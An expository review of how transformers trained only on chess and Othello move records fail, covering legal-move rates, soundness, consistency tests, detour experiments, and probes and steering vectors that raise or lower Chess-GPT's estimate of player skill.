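# Blind spots of transformer models trained on game move sequences

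## Models trained on recorded moves, and what counts as a blind spot

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols, which can be words or game moves, and assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. Researchers have trained some transformers only on records of chess or Othello games, without the rules or a view of the board, and these networks produce moves that are mostly legal and often sensible.

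A *move-sequence model* is a transformer trained only to predict the next move or symbol in recorded games, with no board as input. A *board-reading model* receives the current position at every turn, as most chess and Go programs do. A *blind spot* is a kind of position, reachable by legal play, in which a model fails far more often than its ordinary performance suggests. Much of the interest in blind spots comes from Go, where trained opponents have beaten very strong board-reading programs. Move-sequence models can also fail by playing illegal moves, which conventional programs cannot do.

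### From a game record to a move

Chess games are commonly recorded in two notations. UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation, used by chess programs, writes a move as its starting and destination squares, so a game might begin e2e4 e7e5 g1f3. A pawn's promotion adds one letter, as in e7e8q for a new queen. PGN, the usual file format for published games, gives the piece and the destination instead, as in 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3. It also marks captures and checks, and one experiment on the model Chess-GPT removes the check signs to test how much depends on them. A model trained on UCI gets less help, because a bishop move written Bb5 in PGN is f1b5 in UCI, which doesn't identify the piece.

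Software splits each game record into symbols called tokens; in UCI notation, each square can be one token. At each point in a game, the model *M* takes the sequence *s* of tokens so far and outputs a probability *M(a|s)* for every possible next token *a*. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log *M(a|s)* for the token that came next in the record. This method, called next-token prediction, does not use the result of the game or the quality of the move.

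Playing a move requires a rule for turning the model's probabilities into a choice. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely continuation. *Sampling* draws at random according to the probabilities, often from only the few most likely candidates. With UCI tokens, the model first chooses a starting square and then a destination. Davis and Sukthankar point out in *Decoding Chess Mastery* that one such chess model predicts the likely next move rather than playing to win, so it plays better when the preceding moves resemble a game between strong players.

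### Why the model has to reconstruct the board

Suppose a model is given the opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by the single token f1, and has to predict the next square. A bishop has stood on f1 since the start of the game. White's first move emptied e2, but a white pawn still occupies g2, so the legal destinations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. The record doesn't state where the pieces stand or which squares are legal, so the model has to work this out from the moves or rely on a statistical pattern that happens to give the same answer.

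Applying the rules of chess requires knowing more than where the pieces are. Castling depends on whether the king and rook have moved earlier, and an en passant capture depends on the move just played. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) uses 75 labels to describe a position fully, 64 of them for the squares.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that tracking a chess position from moves written as starting and destination squares is at least as hard as tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as is widely conjectured, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the position for sequences of every length. The proof uses a specially constructed starting board and sequences of unlimited length, so it does not show that a transformer must fail within a normal game.

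Experiments suggest that networks can track the position accurately in normal games but less accurately in unusual ones. Walker and Lyons trained four types of network, one of them a transformer, to output the full position after every move of 10 million human games. The largest versions got all 75 labels right in 99.95 to 99.99% of positions from unseen human games, and in 96.60 to 99.03% of positions from random legal games cut to the same lengths. These networks had an advantage over move-sequence models because they were given the correct board after every move during training.

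### The first systematic test in chess

Much of the later work builds on *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, by Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022). They trained a 12-layer transformer with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on up to 200,000 good-quality games. They tested it on 1,000 partial games, each 51 to 100 moves long and absent from the training data. For each one, they gave the model the moves so far and the starting square of the next move, then checked whether its most probable destination was legal. The test left out pawns, whose movements are limited.

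| Training games | Legal destination, piece actually moved | Legal destination, another movable piece | Exact destination played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

The 97.7% figure measures how often the model predicted a legal destination when the experimenters gave it the starting square of a piece that a good player had chosen to move. Later papers usually quote it as the model's accuracy at predicting legal moves, which is a broader task. When the experimenters picked another movable piece at random, the share of illegal destinations rose from 2.3% to 8.1%.

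The model also needed the whole game. The current position is enough in principle to determine the legal moves, but a move-sequence model isn't given the position, and a piece may not have moved since the opening. When Toshniwal and colleagues restricted one version to the last 50 tokens, about 25 moves, its accuracy with 50,000 training games fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. With 200,000 games they report a smaller fall, to 95.8%, but that row of their table has the same figures as the row for a different architecture, so one of the two may be a copying error.

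The remaining mistakes were very unevenly spread. In an appendix, Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal predictions by cause. Increasing the training set from 15,000 to 200,000 games cut moves that the piece could never make, such as a bishop moving like a rook, from 168 to 1. Moves through an occupied square fell only from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check from 40 to 12. Of those 12, eight came from the 53 positions where the king was already in check, and four from the other 936. When the king was in check and a different piece had to move, the model made this mistake in 7 of 26 cases, and in 16 of 33 when the experimenters picked the piece at random. The counts are small, but they show a blind spot in its mildest form, which is an identifiable kind of position where the model fails at many times its average rate.

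### What a legal-move rate leaves out

The *legal-move rate* is the share of a model's predicted moves that are legal, measured on ordinary unseen games. Even a model with a high rate can be likely to make an illegal move during a game. If each move is legal with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance of *n* legal moves in a row is *pⁿ*, which is about 50% for *p* = 0.977 and *n* = 30. To get through 40 moves without an error in 99% of games, a model would need a rate of about 99.975%. Davis and Sukthankar found in practice that Toshniwal and colleagues' model could regularly play thirty complete moves before an illegal one, which is roughly in line with the 50% estimate or somewhat better.

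Errors are not independent, though, and models with the same average error rate can fail in very different ways. One might have a 2.3% chance of erring in every position, while another might always err in 2.3% of positions and never in the rest. The two look alike against typical play, but the second does much worse against an opponent who has learned which positions it gets wrong.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) shows that chess models with nearly equal legal-move rates can fail at very different rates over whole games. One model, trained on 10 million random games, had a legal-move rate of 99.86%, and another, trained on 16 million human games, had 99.85%. Each model was given 1,000 openings and played both sides from there. The first failed in 26.3% of the continuations and the second in 42.7%. Announcing the end of an unfinished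 game also counted as a failure, which may explain part of the difference. If the second model's errors were independent, its 0.15% error rate would spoil only about 26% of games over 200 moves. The test also did not include an opponent trying to induce errors.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme toy example. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of all states. It contains no information about the board, but the usual measure barely reflects this because the board rarely affects which moves are legal. An opponent could expose the problem by filling one column, since the model would still sometimes pick it.

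### Three failures and a definition

When a model goes wrong, at least three different things may have happened.

An *illegal move* breaks the rules of the game, and any rule-checking program can detect it. The penalty depends on the setting. In Kaggle's Game Arena chess contests, according to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a model receives no list of legal moves and forfeits the game after four failed attempts at one move.

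A *losing move* is legal but leaves the player in a lost position that a better move would have avoided. Detecting one requires judging the position, normally with a much stronger program. The distinction between losing and illegal moves matters for any comparison with Go, because the Go programs lost through legal moves.

An *inconsistent judgement* occurs when a model treats equivalent positions differently. In chess, g1f3 g8f6 b1c3 b8c6 and b1c3 b8c6 g1f3 g8f6 lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues test whether a model accepts the same continuations after both sequences, and call this sequence compression. A corresponding test for a board-reading model might use a mirrored or rotated board. An inconsistency may not hurt the model's play in the current game. For a move-sequence model it is not always even a mistake, because the order of the moves may carry information about who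 is playing, and a good predictor of human moves should use it. It is a mistake, however, for the model to treat a move as legal after one sequence and illegal after the other.

For illegal moves there is a precise standard, which Balogh and Jelasity state as follows. Let *W(s)* be the set of legal continuations after a sequence of moves *s*, and let *m(s)* be the move that the model chooses. Under greedy decoding, *m(s)* is the move *a* with the largest *M(a|s)*. The model is *sound* if

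*m(s)* ∈ *W(s)* for every legal sequence *s* with *W(s)* ≠ ∅.

The final condition excludes finished games. The word "every" matters because soundness covers all legal sequences, including absurd ones that no sensible player would produce, whereas a legal-move rate is an average over the sequences in a set of records. Testing can therefore disprove soundness with one counterexample but can never prove it. A sound model only has to choose a legal move in each position, not identify all of them. The definition applies to a model together with its decoding rule. Transformers normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a model that samples without restriction will eventually play an illegal move, however well it has learned the game.

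An unsound model is not necessarily easy to beat. A failure is *exploitable* if an opponent can cause it deliberately and repeatedly. Because the opponent controls only half of the moves, they must be able to reach the weak position whatever the model replies, or at least given the replies it actually makes. Greedy decoding helps the opponent because the model always answers the same moves in the same way, so a line that has worked once will work again. The check positions in the study by Toshniwal and colleagues illustrate the difference between unsoundness and exploitability. An opponent can often give check, but the experimenters chose which piece the model had to move. Given a free choice, the model might have moved its king, where it made only one such error in 27.

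### Why good games do not teach legality by themselves

After e2e4 e7e5 d1h5 b8c6, White's queen is on h5 and Black has a pawn on h7 with a rook behind it on h8. The move h5h7 is legal but loses the queen for a pawn. The move h5h8 is illegal because the pawn is in the way. Neither move will appear in a collection of good games. Next-token training raises the probability of the recorded move and lowers the probability of each alternative in proportion to its current value. The training signal for this position therefore doesn't distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones.

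Across thousands of games, no queen jumps over a pawn, but queens quite often make captures that look risky, so a network that generalises well could still learn the difference between illegal moves and bad ones. However, it can imitate good players without learning this, and in familiar positions there is little penalty for failing to, because the moves good players make are always legal. The weakness appears when the model has to choose among moves that good players avoid. Toshniwal and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the lower accuracy on randomly chosen pieces, some of which had no sensible move.

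*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) examines a more extreme gap in the records, using chess models trained on games without any check. In 860 first checks where blocking with another piece was a legal reply, the models assigned 44.3% of their probability to legal moves. That share rose to 58.3% once training included replies to checks by knights.

If players choose uniformly at random among the legal moves, every legal move eventually appears, however bad, so a move that never appears in a large enough sample of games is probably illegal. But random games contain no skill for a model to imitate. Othello allows a direct comparison because models have been trained on both random games and tournament games.

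## Othello models trained on random games and on tournament games

Othello has simpler rules than chess, but a reader can tell very little about the board from a list of its moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, usually after 60 moves, and the player with more discs wins.

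One move can recolour discs in up to eight directions, so the colour of a square late in the game depends on many earlier moves. The training records list only the squares played and omit colour changes and missed turns, so a model has to infer even whose turn it is.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on sequences of Othello moves. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads (parallel components that combine information from earlier moves), and it represents each move as 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four. Nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours.

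Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on two sets of Othello games. Their tournament model, "championship", learned from about 112,000 games between human players, 80% of the 140,526 they gathered from two websites. Their random-game model, "synthetic", learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. The experiments in this section measure illegal moves and inconsistent judgements but not losing moves.

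Li and colleagues checked whether each model's most probable next move was legal at every position in validation games the models had not seen. The move was illegal in 0.01% of positions for the random-game model, 5.17% for the tournament model, and 93.29% for an untrained network. If errors were independent, the random-game model would make 60 legal moves in a row about 99% of the time, and the tournament model about 4% of the time.

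To test whether the low error rate came from memorising the training games, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million random games but left out every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on the remainder still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data, so it could not have been replaying memorised games.

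The test doesn't rule out much beyond that. Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may have included some of the test positions. The four possible first moves are also mirror images or rotations of one another, so the missing quarter contained no new kind of position. A network could pass by learning many partial rules that work on most boards, an account known as the "bag of heuristics". To find a blind spot, researchers would have to look for boards where these rules fail.

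### Testing whether a model recognises the same position

Vafa and colleagues also tested both Othello models for sequence compression, introduced earlier, and *sequence distinction*, which is whether a model treats different positions differently. Both tests cover long continuations as well as the next move.

A model gives almost every move some probability, so the tests need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above a threshold *ε*, which they set at 1%. The compression test then works as follows:

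1. Choose a board that two games reached by different sequences of moves, *s₁* and *s₂*.
2. Sample 30 continuations to the end of the game from the model's predictions after *s₁*, using only moves with a probability above *ε*.
3. Check whether the model also gives each of those moves a probability above *ε* after *s₂*.
4. If any move in any continuation falls below the threshold, the pair fails.

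The chess openings 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4 lead to the same position with Black to move, and the same continuations are legal. The second order is rare among good players because Black leaves a pawn undefended on the first move and White declines to take it. Suppose both openings continue 2... Nc6 3. Bb5. If a model trained on human games gives 3... a6 a probability of 50% after the first opening but only 0.8% after the second, the pair fails.

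The distinction test takes two different positions, *q₁* and *q₂*, and looks for continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second. For example, Black has the same legal replies after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 as after 1. e4 e5 2. Nc3, so testing only the next move could not show whether a model had confused the two positions. But after 2... Nc6, White can capture the pawn on e5 with the knight on f3 in the first game, while in the second there is no knight on f3. The continuation b8c6 f3e5, in UCI notation, is therefore legal only in the first game.

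Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that separate the positions in this way, and let *A(s)* be the set that the model accepts after sequence *s*. The model's *recall* is the share of *B* that it accepts after *s₁* and rejects after *s₂*:

recall = |*B* ∩ (*A(s₁)* \ *A(s₂)*)| / |*B*|

*Precision* is calculated over the shortest continuations that the model accepts after *s₁* and rejects after *s₂*. It is the share of them that are legal from *q₁* and illegal from *q₂*. The full sets are too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues estimate both figures from samples.

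| Othello model | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This difference is hard to predict from the legal-move rates of the two trained models, which are 94.83% and 99.99%. The tournament model did no better than an untrained network on compression.

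### Replacing the model's moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models could still play legally after unexpected moves. In their detour test, the model plays a game by greedy decoding, but at each turn, with a fixed probability, the experimenters replace its move with another legal one. They choose the replacement at random or, in the "adversarial" version, use the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The model then continues from the new position. The table shows the share of games that stayed legal to the end.

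| Model and type of replacement | 0% replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament games, random | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Tournament games, least likely | 100% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Random games, random | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Random games, least likely | 100% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

The tournament model's perfect score without replacements seems odd, since the model makes errors in 5% of ordinary positions. Greedy decoding probably explains the score. If every game starts from the same point, the model generates the same game each time, and a game made up of its most probable moves is likely to stay close to the training data.

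In the 1% column, one unusual move was evidently enough to cause the tournament model to make an illegal move in most affected games. With 60 moves and a 1% chance of replacement at each, about 55% of games have no replacement and should remain legal. The other 45% usually have just one. The overall success rate was 66% or 70%, so only about a quarter to a third of the games with replacements can have stayed legal. The samples are small, about 100 games per setting judging by the reported standard errors.

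It also made little difference whether the replacement was random or the model's least likely legal move, so an opponent might not need to search for a special position. Each player chooses about half of the moves, and at a 50% replacement rate the tournament model finished at most 1% of games legally, even with random replacements. This is strong evidence that the weakness is exploitable, but the comparison is imperfect because the replacements fell on both colours. Against a real opponent, the model would always play its preferred move for its own side.

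### How far the tests can be trusted

The compression and distinction scores exaggerate the contrast between the two models, for reasons to do with the threshold and the choice of positions.

In a position with ten legal moves, a perfect predictor of random play gives each a probability of 10%, so a 1% threshold cleanly separates legal from illegal moves. A perfect predictor of tournament play, however, gives many legal moves less than 1% because good players avoid them. The distinction test would count those moves as rejected, and many of its true continuations are such moves because it draws them at random from the legal ones. The tournament model would therefore probably have low recall even if it had learned the rules perfectly.

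A score of zero on the compression test shows that the order of moves affects the tournament model's predictions, because a model that used only the board would give identical probabilities after both sequences and pass at any threshold. But the test is very strict. Each pair of sequences requires about 1,500 comparisons (30 continuations of roughly 50 moves each), and the pair fails if any one of them falls below the threshold. If each comparison had a 0.1% chance of doing so, 78% of pairs would fail. The order of moves can also carry information about the players, as noted earlier, and using that information would lower the score.

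Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold only in a separate experiment, with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. For the model trained on random routes, compression was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1% and 0.99 with 0.0001%. Distinction recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11 over the same range. No threshold made the taxi model look perfect on both tests, but the individual scores depended heavily on the threshold. The random-game Othello model would probably also do worse at 10%, since many of its legal moves would have probabilities close to the cut-off.

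The Othello boards for both tests came from 1,000 simulated random games. These positions were similar to the random-game model's training data but mostly unlike the tournament model's, so the comparison does not separate how consistent each model is from how well it handles games unlike those it was trained on.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found direct evidence that compression failures can be misleading. They examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random routes, using 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model failed the compression test on 94 pairs, yet in all 146 its activations encoded the correct intersection after both routes. The failures arose later, as the rides grew long and unlike the training data. When they moved the destinations further away without changing the initial routes, compression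 fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the model still located itself correctly at the end of the initial routes in 99.8% of cases.

The label "inconsistent judgement" may therefore be misleading, because a model can recognise that two sequences lead to the same position and still fail when it loses track of the position during the continuation. Beckmann and colleagues similarly concluded that individual forced moves in detours disturbed the taxi model no more than other moves did, but that repeated ones pushed it into long rides far from their destination, which it had rarely seen in training. They did not examine the Othello models. The tournament model seems more fragile than the taxi model, as a single replacement was usually enough to make it fail.

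Other researchers have obtained similar results on taxi rides. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of rides legally when random turns replaced 75% of its choices. Vafa and colleagues' model of random routes scored 0.50 and 74% on the same measures. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn raised the compression score to 0.71.

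For the Othello models, the detour result is the most reliable of the three, because it needs no threshold and counts only moves that break the rules. It still favours the random-game model in one respect, because that model was trained on random legal moves, while such moves take the tournament model away from the kind of games it was trained on.

### The number, variety and quality of games

Li and colleagues' two collections differ in at least three ways. The random collection has almost 180 times as many games. It is also more varied, because tournament players follow popular openings and avoid bad positions. Finally, its moves have no strategic purpose, while tournament players try to win. These two models alone are not enough to tell which difference matters.

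Yuan and Søgaard (2025) make some of the missing comparisons in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language-model architectures on different numbers of games from the same two collections, then tested each model on unseen games of the same kind. The table shows the percentage of positions in which the model's most probable move was illegal, for four of the architectures, all trained from scratch.

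| Training games | GPT-2 | Bart | Flan-T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tournament | 17.7 | 16.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| 20,000 random | 26.8 | 31.7 | 23.7 | 34.4 |
| About 113,000 tournament | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 200,000 random | 13.6 | 14.2 | 21.2 | 17.7 |
| 2 million random | 10.4 | 16.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| About 23.8 million random | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

With 20,000 games of each kind, all seven architectures made fewer errors after training on tournament games. They also did better with about 113,000 tournament games than with 2 million random ones. In Li and colleagues' study, the tournament model had a higher error rate, but it trained on far fewer games than the random-game model, and random games led to fewer errors only when there were many millions of them. The higher error rate therefore can't be explained by good games being worse training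 material.

Tournament games are probably also an easier test. Players repeat the same openings and choose from a narrower range of moves, so a model can often find a legal move by copying common patterns. Copying would help on unseen tournament games but would be of little use after a detour. Yuan and Søgaard did not run the detour test, so their results explain the gap in ordinary error rates but not the collapse after an unexpected move.

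More training games didn't always lower the error rate. Bart did slightly worse with 2 million random games than with 200,000, and a version of Flan-T5 already trained on ordinary text went from 25.4% errors with 20,000 random games to 45.0% with 200,000. Yuan and Søgaard used default training settings throughout, so some models may have been trained too briefly or with unsuitable settings. Prior training on text didn't reliably help either. On the full tournament collection, it raised GPT-2's error rate from 5.6% to 13.6% but lowered Mistral's from 4.2% to 3.3%.

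When each model was asked for two moves in a row, the error rates of the models trained from scratch rose to 21.9–28.1% with the full tournament collection and 2.8–5.5% with the full random one. The error rates for the random collection are hard to reconcile with the detour experiment, where a model trained on similar random games played complete games of about 60 moves without an error. The two-move procedure may therefore measure something other than ordinary turn-by-turn play.

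Results from the taxi models hint that the variety of training routes matters separately from their number. Vafa and colleagues trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes and a larger model on 31 million nearly shortest routes, with random changes to simulate traffic. When they replaced 10% of turns with the model's least likely legal turn, the first model completed 6% of rides legally and the second, despite ten times as many routes, completed 4%. A third model, the same size as the second but trained on 91 million random routes, completed almost all of its rides. It also had three times as many routes as the second, so the comparison does not fully separate number from variety, but the size of the improvement points towards variety.

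To settle whether the variety or the number of training games makes an Othello model robust, researchers could train one model on 112,000 random games and another on 20 million games between strong programs, then give both the detour test. Variety would be the main explanation if the small random collection produced a robust model, and number would be if the large expert collection did. A third collection, with strong play from randomly chosen openings, would show whether a model can be trained on a wide range of positions without learning from bad moves throughout the game.

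In chess, even with a large collection of human games to train on, Balogh and Jelasity's human-game model failed more often over whole games than the one trained on random games.

### Weaknesses of the random-game model

The model trained on 20 million random games is close to perfect on most of these tests, but in the eight detour settings with replacements, between 1% and 4% of its games contained an illegal move, averaging about 2%. If errors were independent and occurred at the model's ordinary rate of 0.01% per move, only about 0.6% of games would contain one. The number of failures is small, perhaps 18 in 800 games, but it suggests that the detours led to somewhat harder positions than random play does. Vafa and colleagues do not describe the positions in which the model failed, so it is unclear whether they share a feature that an opponent could aim for.

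Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the random-game model gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is compatible with this because it concerns only the most probable move. Under greedy decoding, a 7.1% share spread over illegal moves usually does no harm, but if the model sampled from all its probabilities, it would play an illegal move about one time in fourteen at that stage.

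*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a different doubt, about how much of the board such models rely on. The researchers trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games, then adapted it to a new task. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, showed the model a few labelled game records, and checked how it labelled the rest. A model that relies on the full board position should give the same label to any two records that end in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71), and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the untrained one's 0.84.

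The model was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. This is a reasonable shortcut for a network trained only to predict the next move. It need not lead to illegal moves, because the transformer can process the whole record again at the next turn and recover a difference that did not matter before. But a model can score almost perfectly on legal play without making full use of the position.

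## Chess-GPT after random openings and with check signs removed

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two move-sequence models, known as Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games from Lichess. Two experiments show that the models' play can depend on the game record as well as the position it leads to. In one, the models played much worse after games began with random moves. In the other, students deleted the signs that mark checks, and the share of illegal moves in check rose from under 1% to over 40%.

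Chess-GPT reads PGN one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters. Writing the move Nf3 takes three predictions, for the piece, the column and the row. The model also predicts the signs for captures ("x", as in Nxf3) and checks ("+", as in Nf3+), so after each move it must predict either a "+" or a space.

The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. The smaller model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger 99.8%. Karvonen had them play Stockfish, an open-source chess program, at its weakest setting. He puts that setting at about 1300 on the Elo scale, where a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Counting a draw as half a win, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger 64%. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the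 tenth turn, so the models were not replaying memorised games.

### Games that begin with random moves

Karvonen then started games with 20 random moves before letting the model take over. Over 5,000 games, the larger model scored 16.7% against the same level of Stockfish, compared with 69.6% from the standard starting position. The smaller model's score fell from 49.6% to 15.7%. (The standard scores differ slightly from those above because Stockfish had a limit on positions searched instead of a time limit.) By the Elo formula, the larger model lost about 420 rating points.

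The smaller model's score fell from 50% to well below it. The large advantage that a random opening can give either side can't explain these results, because it might pull a match's score towards 50% but not away from it. The scores don't separate games the models lost through bad moves from games they lost through illegal ones.

Karvonen's explanation is that the models were imitating weak players. People who open with 20 random moves are probably not good at chess, so an accurate predictor should expect more bad moves from them. If *k* stands for a level of skill, the probability of a move *a* after a record *s* is an average over the possible levels:

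*P(a|s)* = Σₖ *P(k|s)* · *P(a|s, k)*

The first factor is the probability that the player has skill *k*, given the record. The second is the probability that a player of that skill would choose *a*. A strange opening raises the probability that the player is weak, so the predicted move gets worse even if the model could predict a strong player's move.

### The skill probe

The training text contained no ratings, so the models could estimate skill only from the moves. To test whether they did, Karvonen trained a skill probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether White's rating is below 1550 or above 2050. The probe used activations from turns 25 to 35, when there were enough moves to judge skill.

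For the larger model, the probe classified 90.5% of players in normal games correctly. A probe on an untrained network of the same size classified 69.3% correctly, so some clues to skill are available without training the network. An earlier probe that estimated exact ratings was less informative, because most players in the collection were rated between 1550 and 1900 and even a poor estimate would be fairly close. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

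Karvonen then applied the two-group probe to 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This fits his explanation but is weak evidence by itself. The probe had only two possible outputs and was trained on normal games, so it might have classified any unusual game as low-skill. The result also doesn't show that the model's estimate of skill affects its moves.

### Raising the skill signal

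To test for such an effect, Karvonen changed the activations while the models played:

1. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by high-rated players and over 2,000 games by low-rated players.
2. He subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a list of 512 numbers, the skill vector *v*, which points from weak play towards strong play.
3. At several layers of the network, he replaced the activations *x* with *x* + *αv*. A positive *α* raises the skill signal and a negative *α* lowers it.

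The table shows scores over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill signal raised | Skill signal lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Raising the signal after a random opening restored 50% of the larger model's lost score and 46% of the smaller model's. From the standard start it added only three to five percentage points, so it didn't make the models much better in general. Karvonen suggests there was little room to improve there, since the average rating in the training games was 1690, above the models' level.

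These results are much stronger evidence than the probe's classifications. Disturbing a network's activations can easily make it play worse, but a crude disturbance is unlikely to more than double its score. The result also doesn't depend on one way of finding the vector. When Karvonen took it from the probe's weights, the scores after random openings were 42.2% and 24.7%. He reported the best results from various layers and values of *α*, so the figures may slightly overstate the effect.

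Lowering the signal in games from the standard start reduced the larger model's score to 11.9%, below its score after random openings. A change in apparent skill could therefore be enough to cause a loss of that size in familiar positions, although part of the drop may have come from the disturbance itself.

The other half of the lost strength remains unexplained. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the models struggle with games unlike their training data or whether a better intervention would recover more. Adding a vector is a crude method, because nothing changes if *α* is too small and the model produces random characters if it is too large.

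Another of Karvonen's models could help to answer this. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, his first post on the project, describes a 16-layer model trained on games in which Stockfish, rated 3200, played White against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200. A model trained only on such games would have seen almost no weak play by White. If its play still collapsed when it took over as White after a random opening, imitation of weak players could hardly be the reason.

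### Inability and imitation

A model that cannot find good moves in unfamiliar positions needs training on a wider range of games, but if it has some ability to find them and still predicts weak play, changing how it is used may be enough. An opponent would look for difficult positions in the first case and try to make the moves so far look like a game between beginners in the second.

Maia-2 is a cleaner example of imitation because it predicts human moves from the current position and the players' ratings, so researchers can change the ratings without changing the position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 chooses a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in Maia-2's activations. The probes' average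 accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point across the rating settings.

Jiao and colleagues also retrained only the model's output layer, which turns its activations into moves. They trained a separate layer for each concept, using the best move as the target. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves in new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In another test, they left all the weights unchanged and strengthened internal features related to the relevant concept. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

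The retrained layers were trained on the correct answers and lost much of their advantage in positions involving other concepts, so the 82.8% does not measure what Maia-2 could do unaided. Jiao and colleagues had also selected positions that the model already solved at higher ratings. Their experiments show that a network can keep information about a threat while predicting a move that fails to address it, but not that Chess-GPT has equally good information after 20 random moves, when it has to reconstruct a strange position from the move record.

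A model imitates weak play only in response to cues that accompanied weak play in training. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess transformer that follows written instructions about style, such as a request to castle queenside and attack. Asking it to "play badly on purpose" or to play like someone rated 800 made no measurable difference to its strength, because no description in its training data accompanied weak play. Chess-GPT's cue is the quality of the moves, which can't be removed from a game record.

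It is unclear whether an opponent could exploit this. Karvonen's openings were random for both sides, whereas an opponent controls only their own moves. Players on Lichess usually face others of similar strength, so bad moves by one side are some evidence that the other is weak too, and a few bad moves by an opponent might make the model play worse. But those moves would also weaken the opponent's position, so they would help only if the model's play deteriorated enough to outweigh the damage. Karvonen did not test this. Balogh and Jelasity attacked chess models after random openings, but they aimed to cause illegal moves.

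### Removing the check sign

The "+" that marks check in PGN is redundant, because the position already shows whether a king is under attack. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg tested whether the 8-layer model could do without it. This was their final project for a course called ARENA, and they describe it as "5 days of hacking" that may contain bugs.

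Kutasov and Steinberg started from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), an earlier study of Chess-GPT by Karvonen and others, which used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Thirty of these features seemed to indicate that the player to move was in check. Some were more specific, and one responded mostly to checks by knights. When Kutasov and Steinberg switched the features on artificially, the model became much more likely to write "K", the first letter of a king move, so the features do influence its choice.

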